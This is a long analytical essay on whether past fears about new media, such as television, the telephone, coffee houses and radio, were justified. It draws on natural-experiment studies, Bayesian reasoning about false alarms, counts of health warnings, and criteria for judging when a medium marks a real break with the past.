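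Before the 1980s, most Norwegians could watch only the public broadcaster. Cable then brought commercial channels to different municipalities at different times. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2017), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, found that boys who grew up with more exposure to cable television scored lower on ability tests and were less likely to finish high school. The effect was strongest for boys who had cable before or during primary school. Cable did not change girls' graduation rates, and time-use surveys suggest that viewing replaced reading more among boys than among girls.

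Pulse Uganda's *You Are What You Watch* links cable television to a fall in Norwegian IQ scores. Men born in 1987 scored 2 points lower at conscription than men born in 1974, and Hernæs and his co-authors attribute some of the fall to cable.

Italian children also seem to have lost something from commercial television. Silvio Berlusconi, a businessman who later became prime minister, built the network Mediaset by buying local stations, so by 1985 only about half the population received a good signal. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared similar towns with stronger and weaker signals. Mediaset gave 90 per cent of its airtime to light entertainment and films and had no news until 1991, whereas the state broadcaster, RAI, gave more than half of its time to news and education.

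Among people who had been under ten in 1985, a one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of their town's Mediaset signal lowered adult numeracy scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation and literacy scores by a fifth. That is 3 to 4 points on an IQ scale, but the estimate comes from a survey of only 4,598 adults of all ages. Durante and colleagues also studied 1.36 million conscripts who had been 7 to 12 in 1985, and found that the same increase lowered their average intelligence score by only 0.02 to 0.05 on a seven-point scale. Some of the conscripts were older when Mediaset arrived, which might explain part of the difference, but the much larger sample is a reason to expect a small effect.

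### Berlusconi's voters

Putnam thought that watching news made people better citizens and that watching entertainment made them worse ones. Mediaset is a good test of this because at first it showed almost only entertainment. People who had access to Mediaset as children were less interested in politics as adults and less likely to belong to associations. But early access to Mediaset did not reduce turnout in any of the six national elections from 1994 to 2013, so the effect Gentzkow found in America did not recur in Italy.

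Television changed how people voted in Italy. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party gained almost one percentage point for each one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of the signal a town had received from his television channels in 1985. The advantage lasted through five elections, then disappeared in 2013. In that election, the towns with stronger 1985 signals gave extra support to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party hostile to Berlusconi, so loyalty to him cannot explain the switch.

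Durante and colleagues suggest that voters who had grown up with Mediaset found simple political language more appealing. In 34 party manifestos and dozens of television appearances, Berlusconi and his party used plainer language than their rivals. Older viewers, those aged 55 or over in 1985, showed no loss of interest in politics, but they became attached to Mediaset's channels and were more likely to watch its news, which favoured Berlusconi, once it began. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, reply that entertainment programmes also left a cultural legacy, and that people who care about pluralism should pay attention to the values in these programmes as well as to political news.

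The Italian results fit part of Postman's argument, since entertainment did affect politics. But like the estimate of Father Coughlin's influence, they leave out any effect on the whole country at once, so they don't test Postman's larger claim that television changed public debate for everyone, including people who never watched.

### Why the answers differ

These results are consistent if television's effects depended on what it replaced, what it showed and who was watching. American preschoolers in 1950 mostly gave up radio and play for it, while Norwegian boys in the 1980s were more likely to give up reading. Norway's public channel appears to have brought people into politics, but the commercial channels that followed seem to have held back some Norwegian boys. The same programmes could help children who heard little English at home and do nothing for children whose parents read to them.

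The fear that television would stupefy a whole generation was wrong, at least for the first American children to grow up with it. In Norway and Italy, commercial entertainment television did some harm to children's abilities, though probably much less than critics expected. The fear that television would cause civic withdrawal has the best support, with evidence from American voters and Javanese villagers, but the effect depended on what people watched. The fear about violence received more official attention than any of the others but remains unsettled, because the inquiries relied on evidence that could not separate the effect of violent programmes from other influences in a child's life.

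Hardly anyone predicted some of the other effects. The clearest rise in crime was in petty theft, not the gun violence that critics expected viewers to imitate. *Sesame Street*, which Postman distrusted, seems to have helped preschoolers who could receive it to keep up with their grade at school. GeekDad's *Natural Experiments* (2012) describes research on Indian villages that got cable television, where women gained more autonomy, had fewer children and became less likely to accept domestic violence. Some of the women may only have learned which answers an interviewer would approve of, but that would not explain the fall in births. In Brazil, divorce rose in places that began to receive Rede Globo's soap operas, a change that could be harmful or beneficial depending on the marriage.

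## How much do past false alarms tell us about a new one?

Print, radio and television each proved some critics right and others wrong, and several of the fears remain untested. In arguments about newer technologies, though, people mostly cite the false alarms. The author of the blog post *Technophobia* (2026) was amused by dire predictions about AI, because they recalled an old article on the "intense fear" that greeted the telephone. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

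1. People feared earlier media.
2. Those fears were wrong.
3. So the fear of this new medium is probably wrong too.

Cal Newport, who wrote *Digital Minimalism*, often hears a version of this argument from interviewers who ask whether worry about smartphones is a passing panic. He objects that it infers that all such fears are wrong because some were. Some technologies that frightened people turned out to be benign, but people had good reason to fear others, such as nuclear weapons and unregulated industrial food. Concluding that a new fear is "probably" wrong avoids his objection, but only if someone has counted how often past fears were wrong across a fair sample of cases.

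### Which alarms people remember

Most collections of past panics are biased samples, because the collectors went looking for panics. The writer Louis Anslow created Pessimists Archive, which Freethink describes as a project to jog memories of the "hysteria, technophobia, and moral panic" that new things often provoke. In an episode on the telegraph, the host of the Pessimists Archive podcast promises to show that "the things we think are unique today" have been around for generations. The examples are real, but an archive of alarms leaves out technologies that arrived quietly, so readers can't use it to work out how often a new technology causes alarm.

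People often cite the telephone as an example of a past panic, but it probably isn't one. For a New York Times article published in March 2026, nineteen days before *Technophobia*, the writer Andrew Heisel reviewed more than 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that contained "telephone" or "phone" during the technology's first thirty years. He found no evidence of panic. The sociologist Claude Fischer had also written, in *America Calling*, that there was "little serious controversy" about the telephone.

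People did complain about the telephone. *True Stuff* reproduces an early newspaper piece whose author called it "the most dangerous of all" and wondered whether science had overstepped its moral bounds. *The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines* reports that the *British Medical Journal* warned in 1889 of "telephone tinnitus", with buzzing ears, giddiness and nervous excitability. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a critic who objected to the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women", and describes a telephone manager who was annoyed to find in 1909 that 30 per cent of calls were idle gossip. Even Alexander Graham Bell refused to have a telephone in his study, according to Defector's *Oh No, The Phones* (2026), a review of James Gleick's new history of the device.

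These complaints were much milder than the Senate hearings and public burnings that comic books provoked. Heisel's search would miss worries that never reached a newspaper, but it is a much better test than a handful of quotations, because he defined what he would look at and could have found a panic if there had been one. Vox's *150 years ago, nine words changed the world* (2026) suggests that the telephone was too useful to fear, but usefulness can't be the whole explanation, since cars were useful too and, as Vox acknowledges, caused far more alarm.

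A single new medium that arrived without a panic is enough to refute the idea that people panic over every new medium, which many users of the argument take for granted, though it doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Fears that came true

The oldest fear people cite is about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, composed around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. The king answers that writing will weaken memory, because people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their own memories, and that they will seem wise without being so. Socrates himself adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back.

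The king was at least partly right about memory, though readers usually take Socrates' complaint as a joke at his own expense, since we know it only because Plato wrote it down. *The Doomers Were Right*, a 2025 essay by the blogger algon33, points out that educated people once recited epic poems from memory and no longer do, and that memorising has lost much of its value. The essay makes the same case about textile machines, which did put people out of work, and coffee houses, which did shelter revolutionaries. algon33 still thinks that books, looms and coffee houses were all worth having. On this view, the critics foresaw real losses but exaggerated them and missed the benefits.

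The fear of coffee houses had good grounds. In December 1675 Charles II of England ordered them to close, complaining that people met there to spread false reports about his government, but he backed down before the order took effect. The blogger Scott Alexander notes that people who organised in coffee houses helped to bring about both the Glorious Revolution, which removed Charles's brother from the throne in 1688, and the French Revolution. In July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café, two days before the fall of the Bastille. It is hard to say how much the coffee houses contributed, since plotters could have met in taverns instead. Whether their contribution was a harm or a benefit depends on one's view of the revolutions.

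When people say that a past fear was "wrong", they may mean that the predicted change never happened, or that it happened and later generations didn't mind. The blog post *Our Little Apocalypses* argues that we move on from such losses largely because we forget them or never felt them ourselves. People who judge the decline of oral poetry today never had it themselves. We forget gains too, since people who have always had books rarely notice what books give them. Later approval is therefore poor evidence either way about whether the critics were right to object.

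algon33 overreaches in places. The essay asserts that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but the best study of early American television found almost no effect on children's test scores. Some fears were plainly false, such as Adrien Baillet's prediction that too many books would return Europe to barbarism. Others, such as the fear of radio thrillers, never got a proper test. A person who says that the old fears were wrong has usually counted the untested ones, and the changes that people came to accept, as false alarms.

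### The argument from coffee

Alexander brought up coffee houses because he kept coming across a simple argument that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe. He called the supposed disaster the "coffeepocalypse" and wrote that he could not understand how intelligent people found the argument convincing. algon33 attributes a similar comparison to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. One false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which nobody had denied. Someone on the other side could equally cite tobacco or leaded petrol, which did enormous harm before people worried about them enough.

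Alexander considers several ways the argument might be sound. The coffee story may be meant to refute people who are certain that AI will be a disaster, but few people claim to be certain. It may instead be meant to remind the listener of many other panics that came to nothing. In that case, he says, the speaker needs to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has.

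He also considered whether the story might be one small piece of evidence among many, as Russia's good tanks would be in a forecast of who will win a war. Hearing about the tanks should shift our opinion a little if the speaker came across the fact by chance, but hardly at all if the speaker was looking for facts that favour Russia. Lists of past panics mostly come from people looking for examples that support their case.

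Alexander admits that people who share his worries use the same kind of argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. That story cannot show that dangerous AI is possible, just as past fears about coffee cannot show that AI is safe.

The argument is easier to defend when it is aimed at the alarm instead of the technology. Suppose someone thinks a new medium is harmful mainly because parents, teachers and senators are frightened of it. It is then fair to reply that parents, teachers and senators were just as frightened of *Tales from the Crypt*. The reply removes that reason for believing in the harm but not any others, including any studies of the medium itself. Heer (2026), in *Is It the Phones?*, quotes the *Boston Review* writer Lorna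 Finlayson, who makes a similar distinction. She finds the evidence behind the present alarm over phones weak, but adds that having both good and bad sides does not make a technology neutral.

### How much an alarm should change an opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this defence precise. It gives the chance that a technology is harmful once we know that people are alarmed about it:

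P(harm | alarm) = P(alarm | harm) × P(harm) / P(alarm)

The upright bar means "given". P(harm) is the prior, the chance we would have given before hearing of any alarm.

Imagine 100 new technologies, of which 20 are seriously harmful, so the prior is 20 per cent. People are quick to panic, and they do so over 95 per cent of the harmful technologies and 90 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes 19 justified alarms and 72 false ones:

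19 / (19 + 72) ≈ 21 per cent

In this imaginary world, nearly four alarms in five are false, so a sceptic can truthfully say that most panics came to nothing. But a technology that causes alarm has a 21 per cent chance of being harmful, slightly higher than the 20 per cent we started with. The long record of false alarms makes a new alarm almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the technology any less likely to be harmful.

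If people panicked over only 30 per cent of the harmless technologies, there would be 24 false alarms instead of 72:

19 / (19 + 24) ≈ 44 per cent

More than half of the alarms would still be false, but an alarm would now more than double our estimate of the chance that a technology is harmful. The lack of an alarm would also be evidence of safety, since only one of the 57 technologies introduced without one would be harmful.

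| Share of harmful technologies that cause alarm | Share of harmless technologies that cause alarm | Chance of harm after an alarm | Chance of harm without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| 95% | 30% | 44% | 2% |
| 50% | 30% | 29% | 15% |

The last row allows for neglected dangers such as leaded petrol. In all three rows, people panic more often over harmful technologies than over harmless ones, so an alarm raises the estimated chance of harm. A sceptic who finds an outcry reassuring would have to believe that people panic more often over harmless technologies. That could be true, since a severed head on a comic book is easier to notice than lead in exhaust fumes, but it would need evidence.

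These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for media. Heisel's work on the telephone is a reason to doubt that as many as 90 per cent of harmless technologies cause alarm, though we can't work out the real share from one case.

A sceptic can also use history to argue for a lower prior. If few new media had ever done serious harm, it would be sensible to start with a low expectation of harm from the next one. But showing this would require a survey of what all new media did, including the ones nobody feared, rather than a collection of foolish remarks by critics.

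### Counting health warnings

For health hazards, researchers have tried to do the counting. The engineer and sociologist Allan Mazur (2004), in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, examined 31 warnings that became public controversies in the United States between 1948 and 1971, on subjects such as fluoridated water, contraceptive pills and nuclear weapons tests. He took the cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, so he had not picked them to suit a conclusion, and by his time there were about three decades of further science to judge them by. He found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not:

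18 / 31 ≈ 58 per cent

The figure is rough. Lawless chose disputes that had attracted attention, and even if the 31 cases had been a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 74 per cent. But 18 valid warnings out of 31 would be very unlikely if alarms about technology nearly always came to nothing.

Mazur also looked for signs people could have used early on to judge which warnings to believe. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Valid warnings were also more likely to appear on their own, without a run of other scares around them. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, reports that warnings hyped by journalists or their sources were neither more nor less likely to be valid than the rest. In Bayes' terms,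 a warning's origin was some evidence of whether it was true, but hype was not, because true and false warnings were about equally likely to be hyped.

These signs would have misled people about one of the most important warnings of the period. When Rachel Carson attacked the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962), she was not working as a scientist at a research institution. Her readers also remembered two recent alarms, a false one over cranberries and a true one over the drug thalidomide.

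Another approach is to judge the person who gives the warning. *Warnings*, a book reviewed by NDU Press (2017), looks for modern Cassandras, named after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The book combines several factors into a "Cassandra coefficient", but an analyst must judge each factor subjectively. Mazur's signs are cruder, but he checked them against warnings that failed as well as warnings that came true.

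We still can't get the rates for Bayes' rule from his study, because every case in it began with an alarm. A reviewer for the library journal *Choice* remarked that no comparable study exists of ignored warnings that later proved true. We therefore know roughly how often these alarms were right, but not whether technologies that caused alarm were more dangerous than those that didn't.

### Eighty-eight alleged mistakes

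In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases from the literature that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They classed four as "regulatory false positives", meaning that regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist.

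| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Four out of 88, or under 5 per cent, is the share of critics' accusations of false alarm that held up under a strict definition, not the base rate of false alarms. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened enough British parents to bring vaccination rates down, but it doesn't count here because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. An estimate of how often public fear is mistaken would have to include that case and others like the scare over coffee and pancreatic cancer.

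Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. They may be right, but they did not search for ignored dangers by the same method. The agency's earlier volume contained only cases of ignored dangers, because its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable.

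Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had first presented the same 88 cases in their article *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that the article labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" on poor grounds. According to Cox, it sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption, such as how much contaminated soil a child might swallow, as a measurement, or a claimed statistical association as a proven cause. Cox argued that researchers using such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, and would therefore find few false positives.

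The list partly supports him. It includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate among the real risks, although American food regulators class it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently. Their main point still holds, since the critics' supposed false alarms include global warming, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. But with 32 of the 88 cases undecided, nobody can use the list to calculate a precise rate of false alarms or of real risks.

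### From chemicals to media

Neither count applies directly to media. Saccharin is the same substance in every country, whereas the effect of a medium depends heavily on who controls it and what people did before it arrived. Radio first hurt the Nazis and then helped them when control of the stations changed, so an overall verdict on radio would hide both effects.

Toxicologists can also give a chemical to some rats and withhold it from others, but once almost every home has a television, researchers have few people left to compare with viewers. Doctors agree that a tumour is bad, whereas the rise in divorce that followed Brazilian soap operas harmed some people and freed others.

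Mazur's most useful sign may also be weaker for media. Respectable credentials lent weight to Fredric Wertham's claims about comics, Mary Preston's about radio thrillers and Hadley Cantril's about the *War of the Worlds* panic, but these claims later turned out to be fabricated, unproven or easy to misread.

Researchers could still copy the method by listing every medium that reached, say, a tenth of American homes, and only then looking up which ones caused alarm and what each one did. But the list would be short. If three media out of twelve turned out to have done serious harm, the estimated rate would be 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from about 9 to 53 per cent, which is wide enough to be consistent with both a sceptic's view and an alarmist's.

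### Warnings that people heeded

Any count of false alarms made in hindsight also goes wrong when people act on a warning, because a warning that prevented harm can later look like a false alarm. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which meat companies use to cure bacon, can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. Banning nitrites would have been dangerous, because they also prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead told companies to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after an inspection programme began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Two critics later called the episode one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

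Successes like this one make old warnings look mistaken. Suppose ten out of twenty warnings are sound, and people act in time to prevent the harm in four of those ten cases. A historian who later looks for damage will find it in only six cases, and will report that 30 per cent of the warnings were sound when the true figure was 50 per cent.

Warnings about media may also have prevented some of the harm they predicted. American stations stopped selling airtime to Father Coughlin around 1940, and nobody can say how much influence he would have had if he had stayed on the air through the war. But this argument is easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. The claim is believable for bacon because inspectors measured the nitrosamines as they disappeared. Nobody made a comparable measurement before and after the comic-book code.

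People can also be right to act on a warning that turns out to be false. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, similar to the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States an estimated $7 billion. If vaccination would have prevented another loss of that size, it was worth the price as long as the chance of a pandemic was at least:

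135 million / 7,000 million ≈ 2 per cent

If the vaccine had prevented only half of the loss, the threshold would have been 4 per cent. Every known new strain had led to a major epidemic, so the chance must have looked far higher than that. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine, and some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and stopped the programme.

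As the swine flu programme shows, precautions can also do harm, sometimes to people who were not worried themselves. Feifer (2018) mentions a doctor who in 1852 reported a woman "incurably insane from reading novels", and another who warned in 1896 that cycling could displace the womb. Feifer believes such warnings were meant to limit women's access to books and to the world outside the home. Whatever the doctors intended, a woman who took their advice gave up reading or cycling for no benefit.

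### The odds of living in an exceptional time

The 20 per cent prior in the Bayes example was only an illustration. In 2024 Scott Alexander and the writer Freddie deBoer argued over what the prior should be for the strongest form of the claim, that people now alive will see the most important change in human history.

DeBoer reasoned that modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and will probably last at least 50,000 more. A 100-year life covers 1/3,000 of that span. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within one's own lifetime, and people have obvious psychological reasons for believing that it does.

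Alexander replied that neither people nor inventions are spread evenly through time. For most of those 250,000 years, the human population was tiny and its tools hardly changed. Demographers commonly estimate that about 7 per cent of all the people ever born are alive now. Someone who counts lives instead of years therefore starts with a probability about 200 times higher than deBoer's.

The choice greatly affects how much evidence the claim needs. To think the claim as likely as not, a person who starts from one in 3,000 needs evidence about 3,000 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, while a person who starts from 7 per cent needs evidence only about 13 times more probable. The record of past technologies doesn't settle whether to count years, lives or inventions, so Alexander seems right that the prior can't decide the question and that people have to look at the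 technology itself.

DeBoer is right, though, that the feeling of living at a turning point is very weak evidence that we are at one. Johann Georg Heinzmann had that feeling about novel reading in 1795.

Most fears about media are far more modest than the claim that we live in the most important century. Television, for example, could lower turnout at American elections even if that claim is false.

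## What separates a real break from recurring alarm?

Historians and social scientists have no agreed checklist for deciding whether a new medium is a real break with the past. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) report in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* that even scientific organisations examining the same issue, social media and adolescent mental health, reached different conclusions and recommended different policies. Lists of evidence tend to come from one side of the debate. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, sets out seven lines of evidence, including what parents, teachers and clinicians say they have seen. Such reports are worth collecting, but parents in the 1930s were just as sincere when they said that radio thrillers gave their children nightmares.

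A real break, or discontinuity, here means a change that departs clearly from the earlier trend and would not have happened without the technology. The seven criteria below combine methods from several fields. They concern the medium itself, whereas Allan Mazur's signs of a valid warning mostly concern who gives it.

1. The medium reaches many people quickly (from market statistics and research on how innovations spread).
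2. It affects people through a new mechanism, which somebody named before seeing the results (from experimental science).
3. An outcome departs from its own earlier trend (from statistics and economic history).
4. The change follows the medium's arrival from place to place (from economics and epidemiology).
5. Experiments or natural experiments support the link (from medicine and economics).
6. The effect is large beside other causes and beside earlier media (from history).
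7. Institutions cannot adjust in time, or nobody can undo the effect (from technology policy).

Only the evidence on trends, places, experiments and size bears directly on how much a medium changed, so the criteria can't simply be added up.

### Reach and mechanism

Researchers measure a medium's reach by the share of people or homes that have it, the years it took to reach that share, and the hours people spend on it. According to figures Orben cites, Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940.

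Such counts can mislead because they measure supply rather than use. Alexis de Tocqueville thought America had so many newspapers because its citizens needed them to govern their towns. The sociologist Michael Schudson points out in *Toward a Troubleshooting Manual for Journalism History* that most weekly papers of the time printed little local news. Many small towns had a paper because their founders hoped it would attract settlers. In 1857, the founders of Emporia, Kansas, started a paper within months of establishing the town and mailed nearly every copy of the first issue to the East, where they hoped to find buyers for town lots.

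Fast adoption can also make people dismiss older technologies too soon. The historian David Edgerton, in *Creole technologies and global histories*, complains that most histories confuse the invention of a technology with its use. In Britain, the use of transport horses peaked in the early twentieth century, long after the railways came, because trains delivered goods that horses then had to haul across town. In 1924 the country's largest railway company owned about 10,000 locomotives and 10,000 horses. In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* (2007), Edgerton adds that technologies had their impact much later than people assume, and often in a different form. The first decade may therefore be too early to judge a medium, and anyone doing so should also check whether people have given up the old one.

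For the second criterion, the mechanism of harm matters more than the device. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that a newly discovered way of causing harm predicts regulatory difficulty and delay better than a new technology does. Cars were already familiar in the 1950s when a scientist in Los Angeles worked out that their exhaust produced smog, and regulators had a long fight over it. A new kind of factory that emits a familiar pollutant is easier to deal with. Displacement is also an old mechanism, so a new device that keeps children from sleeping could do them real harm without being a break by this criterion.

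To apply the criterion, researchers write down which feature of the medium should matter, for whom and with what result, before they look at the data. Otherwise they can find a plausible cause for almost any result. The researchers who tentatively blamed television's advertisements for a rise in larceny could have explained a rise in burglary in the same way. Researchers applying the criterion can also miss a real harm, because its mechanism can go unnoticed for years. Factories had been making chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, for decades before two chemists showed in the 1970s that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

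### Trends, places and experiments

Researchers look for a break from a trend by projecting the earlier figures forward and seeing how far the later ones differ. The answer can depend on what they count. Schudson describes a study by Gerald Baldasty, who found that politics took up 50.5 per cent of the news in five American papers around 1831 and 19.4 per cent in eight big-city papers of 1897. Baldasty concluded that commerce had driven out political debate. But the later papers were much bigger, and seven of the eight printed more political news in a week than any of the earlier ones.

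A sharp change can also have another cause that happens to arrive at the same time. Many historians of journalism believe that the telegraph made reporting less partisan, because wire services had to sell the same story to papers of both parties. Donald Shaw tested this on Wisconsin newspapers' coverage of presidential campaigns:

| Period | Share of campaign stories that came by wire | Bias in the news |
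|---|---|---|
| 1852 to 1880 | Rose from 0 to 47 per cent | Rose slightly |
| 1880 to 1884 | Rose from 47 to 89 per cent | Fell sharply |

If wire copy forced writers to be neutral, the first increase should also have reduced bias, unless the telegraph had an effect only above some threshold that nobody had predicted. Schudson offers another explanation for the fall in bias. Most Wisconsin papers were Republican, and in 1884 several of the country's leading Republican papers abandoned their own party's candidate, James G. Blaine. This explanation is also untested, but it shows that the timing alone doesn't establish that the telegraph caused the fall.

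Comparing places helps show whether a medium caused a change, because another cause is less likely to have spread to the same places. If television reduced newspaper circulation, for instance, circulation should have fallen wherever television spread. Schudson cites Leo Bogart's figures showing that between 1964 and 1984, when television became nearly universal in industrialised countries, newspaper circulation per person rose in as many of those countries as it fell in. Television may still have hurt American papers, but something else, such as the move to the suburbs, must have determined whether circulation fell.

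Comparing places that got a medium early with places that got it later is misleading if the early places were already different, as the big cities that got early television were. The comparison is also impossible when a medium reaches everyone in the same month.

Experiments and natural experiments address the first problem, but they can miss effects that spread between people. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that reviews of social media research tend to give more weight to randomised experiments when they conflict with other studies. It describes social media as a complex system, with effects on whole groups that studies of individuals are poorly suited to detect.

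Suppose a medium lowers a person's trust in her neighbours by 1 point if she uses it, and by another 4 points if everyone around her does. If researchers pay a few people to give it up, their trust rises by only 1 point, because they still live among users. Trust would be 5 points higher in a town that never had the medium. The experiment correctly measures what happens when one person quits, but it misses four-fifths of the medium's effect.

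### Size

Schudson's main complaint is that people who study the media start out convinced that the media matter, when the importance of journalism "is to be demonstrated, not assumed". One leading textbook credited the *Federalist* papers, newspaper essays in favour of the proposed American constitution, with winning the fight to ratify it. The essays' immediate aim was to persuade New Yorkers to elect delegates who supported it, but voters there chose 46 opponents and 19 supporters, and the state ratified only after ten others had.

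The same textbook repeated the old story that sensational newspapers pushed the United States into war with Spain in 1898. Schudson answers with research on President McKinley, who rarely saw those papers and had threatened Spain with intervention from the start of his Cuban policy. Historians who had read the newspapers believed the story, while those who had studied the McKinley administration found little reason to mention the newspapers. To judge how much a medium contributed to an event, researchers therefore have to study the other causes as closely as the medium.

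Anyone judging a new medium also has to decide what to compare it with. *The Value of Counterfactual Analysis*, in Technology's Stories, gives the basic test: if B would have happened without A, then A did not cause B. The test needs care when there are substitutes. An American Scientist review of Edgerton's history of twentieth-century technology quotes his view that "alternatives exist for nearly all technologies". Without radio, Father Coughlin might have published a newspaper, so radio's effect is the difference between what his broadcasts did and what that newspaper would have done. That difference can be small even though the broadcasts did change votes.

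### A medium as a product of its society

All these tests treat the medium as something that arrives from outside and then acts on people. Williams (1974), in *The Technology and the Society*, argues this is a mistake. He sorts nine things people may mean by saying television has altered our world into two groups. In one, television is the cause, and certain events would not have happened without it. In the other, television serves needs society already had, and without it "we would still be manipulated or mindlessly entertained" in some other way. Williams rejects both because they assume inventions appear by themselves. He thinks people looked for radio and television with particular purposes in mind.

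Williams's main example is the radio set. By the 1920s industrial work had moved many people away from their relatives, and they were spending more of their time and money on small family homes, a way of life he calls "mobile privatisation". They wanted news from outside, and manufacturers wanted something to sell them, so companies built cheap receivers for the home before anyone had worked out what to broadcast. The technology did not have to be used at home. The Nazis also organised compulsory listening groups and put receivers in the streets.

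Trends alone are hard to interpret. Families who moved to a suburb might have bought a television and left their clubs for the same reason, in which case television would look like the cause of a withdrawal that had already begun. A natural experiment can address this problem, but it measures only the effect of the medium that a particular society chose to build. Gentzkow's finding that television reduced voter turnout applies to American commercial networks, and public television in Norway seems to have had the opposite effect.

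Williams goes too far when he insists that communications systems in no way created new social conditions. A technology that people developed for a purpose can still have effects nobody wanted, such as an increase in larceny from television.

### Effects that the tests might miss

Marshall McLuhan offers the most direct challenge to testing one outcome at a time. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he argues that a medium's important effects come from its form, although people look for them in its content. A railway created new kinds of cities whatever freight it carried, and electric light, which has no content, changed what people could do at night. In his view, media gradually change how people perceive the world, rather than working "at the level of opinions or concepts."

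McLuhan applies this to the study of Canadian towns by Wilbur Schramm and his colleagues. He thinks they had "nothing to report" because they measured viewing hours, programme preferences and vocabulary. He adds that the same methods would have revealed nothing in 1500 about how printing changed human psychology, although print went on to create individualism and nationalism.

Historians who follow Elizabeth Eisenstein have a more specific version of the objection. If print helped science by letting scholars compare many texts, scholars in towns without a press also benefited, because they could order books from elsewhere. Comparing cities with and without presses would then understate the effect of print, and might miss it altogether.

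This is a good reason not to treat a null result as proof that a medium changed nothing. Early researchers could also have chosen the wrong outcomes or looked too soon. But McLuhan is wrong that Schramm had nothing to report. The study measured displacement, which does not depend on what is on the screen and so is the kind of effect McLuhan said researchers were ignoring.

McLuhan's own historical example also counts against the idea that a medium's form alone decides its effect. Following Tocqueville, he says that print made the French a uniform nation and so prepared the way for their revolution. England also had print but no such revolution, which he attributes to the strength of common law and Parliament. On this account, the effect of print depends on institutions. Williams, in *Television*, objects that if a medium has the same effect whoever controls it, there is no point in arguing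 politically about who should. German radio is strong evidence for Williams here, because its effect reversed when control of the stations changed.

McLuhan's claim about perception may still be true, but to use it to show that a new medium is a real break, someone would have to say what people would do differently as a result, and then compare people who had the medium with people who did not.

### Collingridge's dilemma

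The last criterion concerns adjustment and comes from research on technology policy. Analysts can measure the time between the first good evidence of harm and an effective rule, and the cost of changing course. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that David Collingridge treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to correct.

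A slow response does not necessarily mean that the medium is hard to control. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) lists growing government dysfunction as one reason law lags behind technology. If that is right, a medium that arrives today will meet this criterion more easily than radio did, even if it is no harder to regulate.

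Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, describes a deeper problem. Besides the difficulty of late control, people cannot predict a technology's social effects while it is new and still cheap to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, notes that Collingridge never wrote this out as a formal dilemma. In that form it runs roughly as follows:

1. Society tries to control a technology either early or late.
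2. If it tries early, it does not know enough about the harm to justify control.
3. If it tries late, control is slow and costly.
4. So society either lacks the knowledge it needs or pays a high price.

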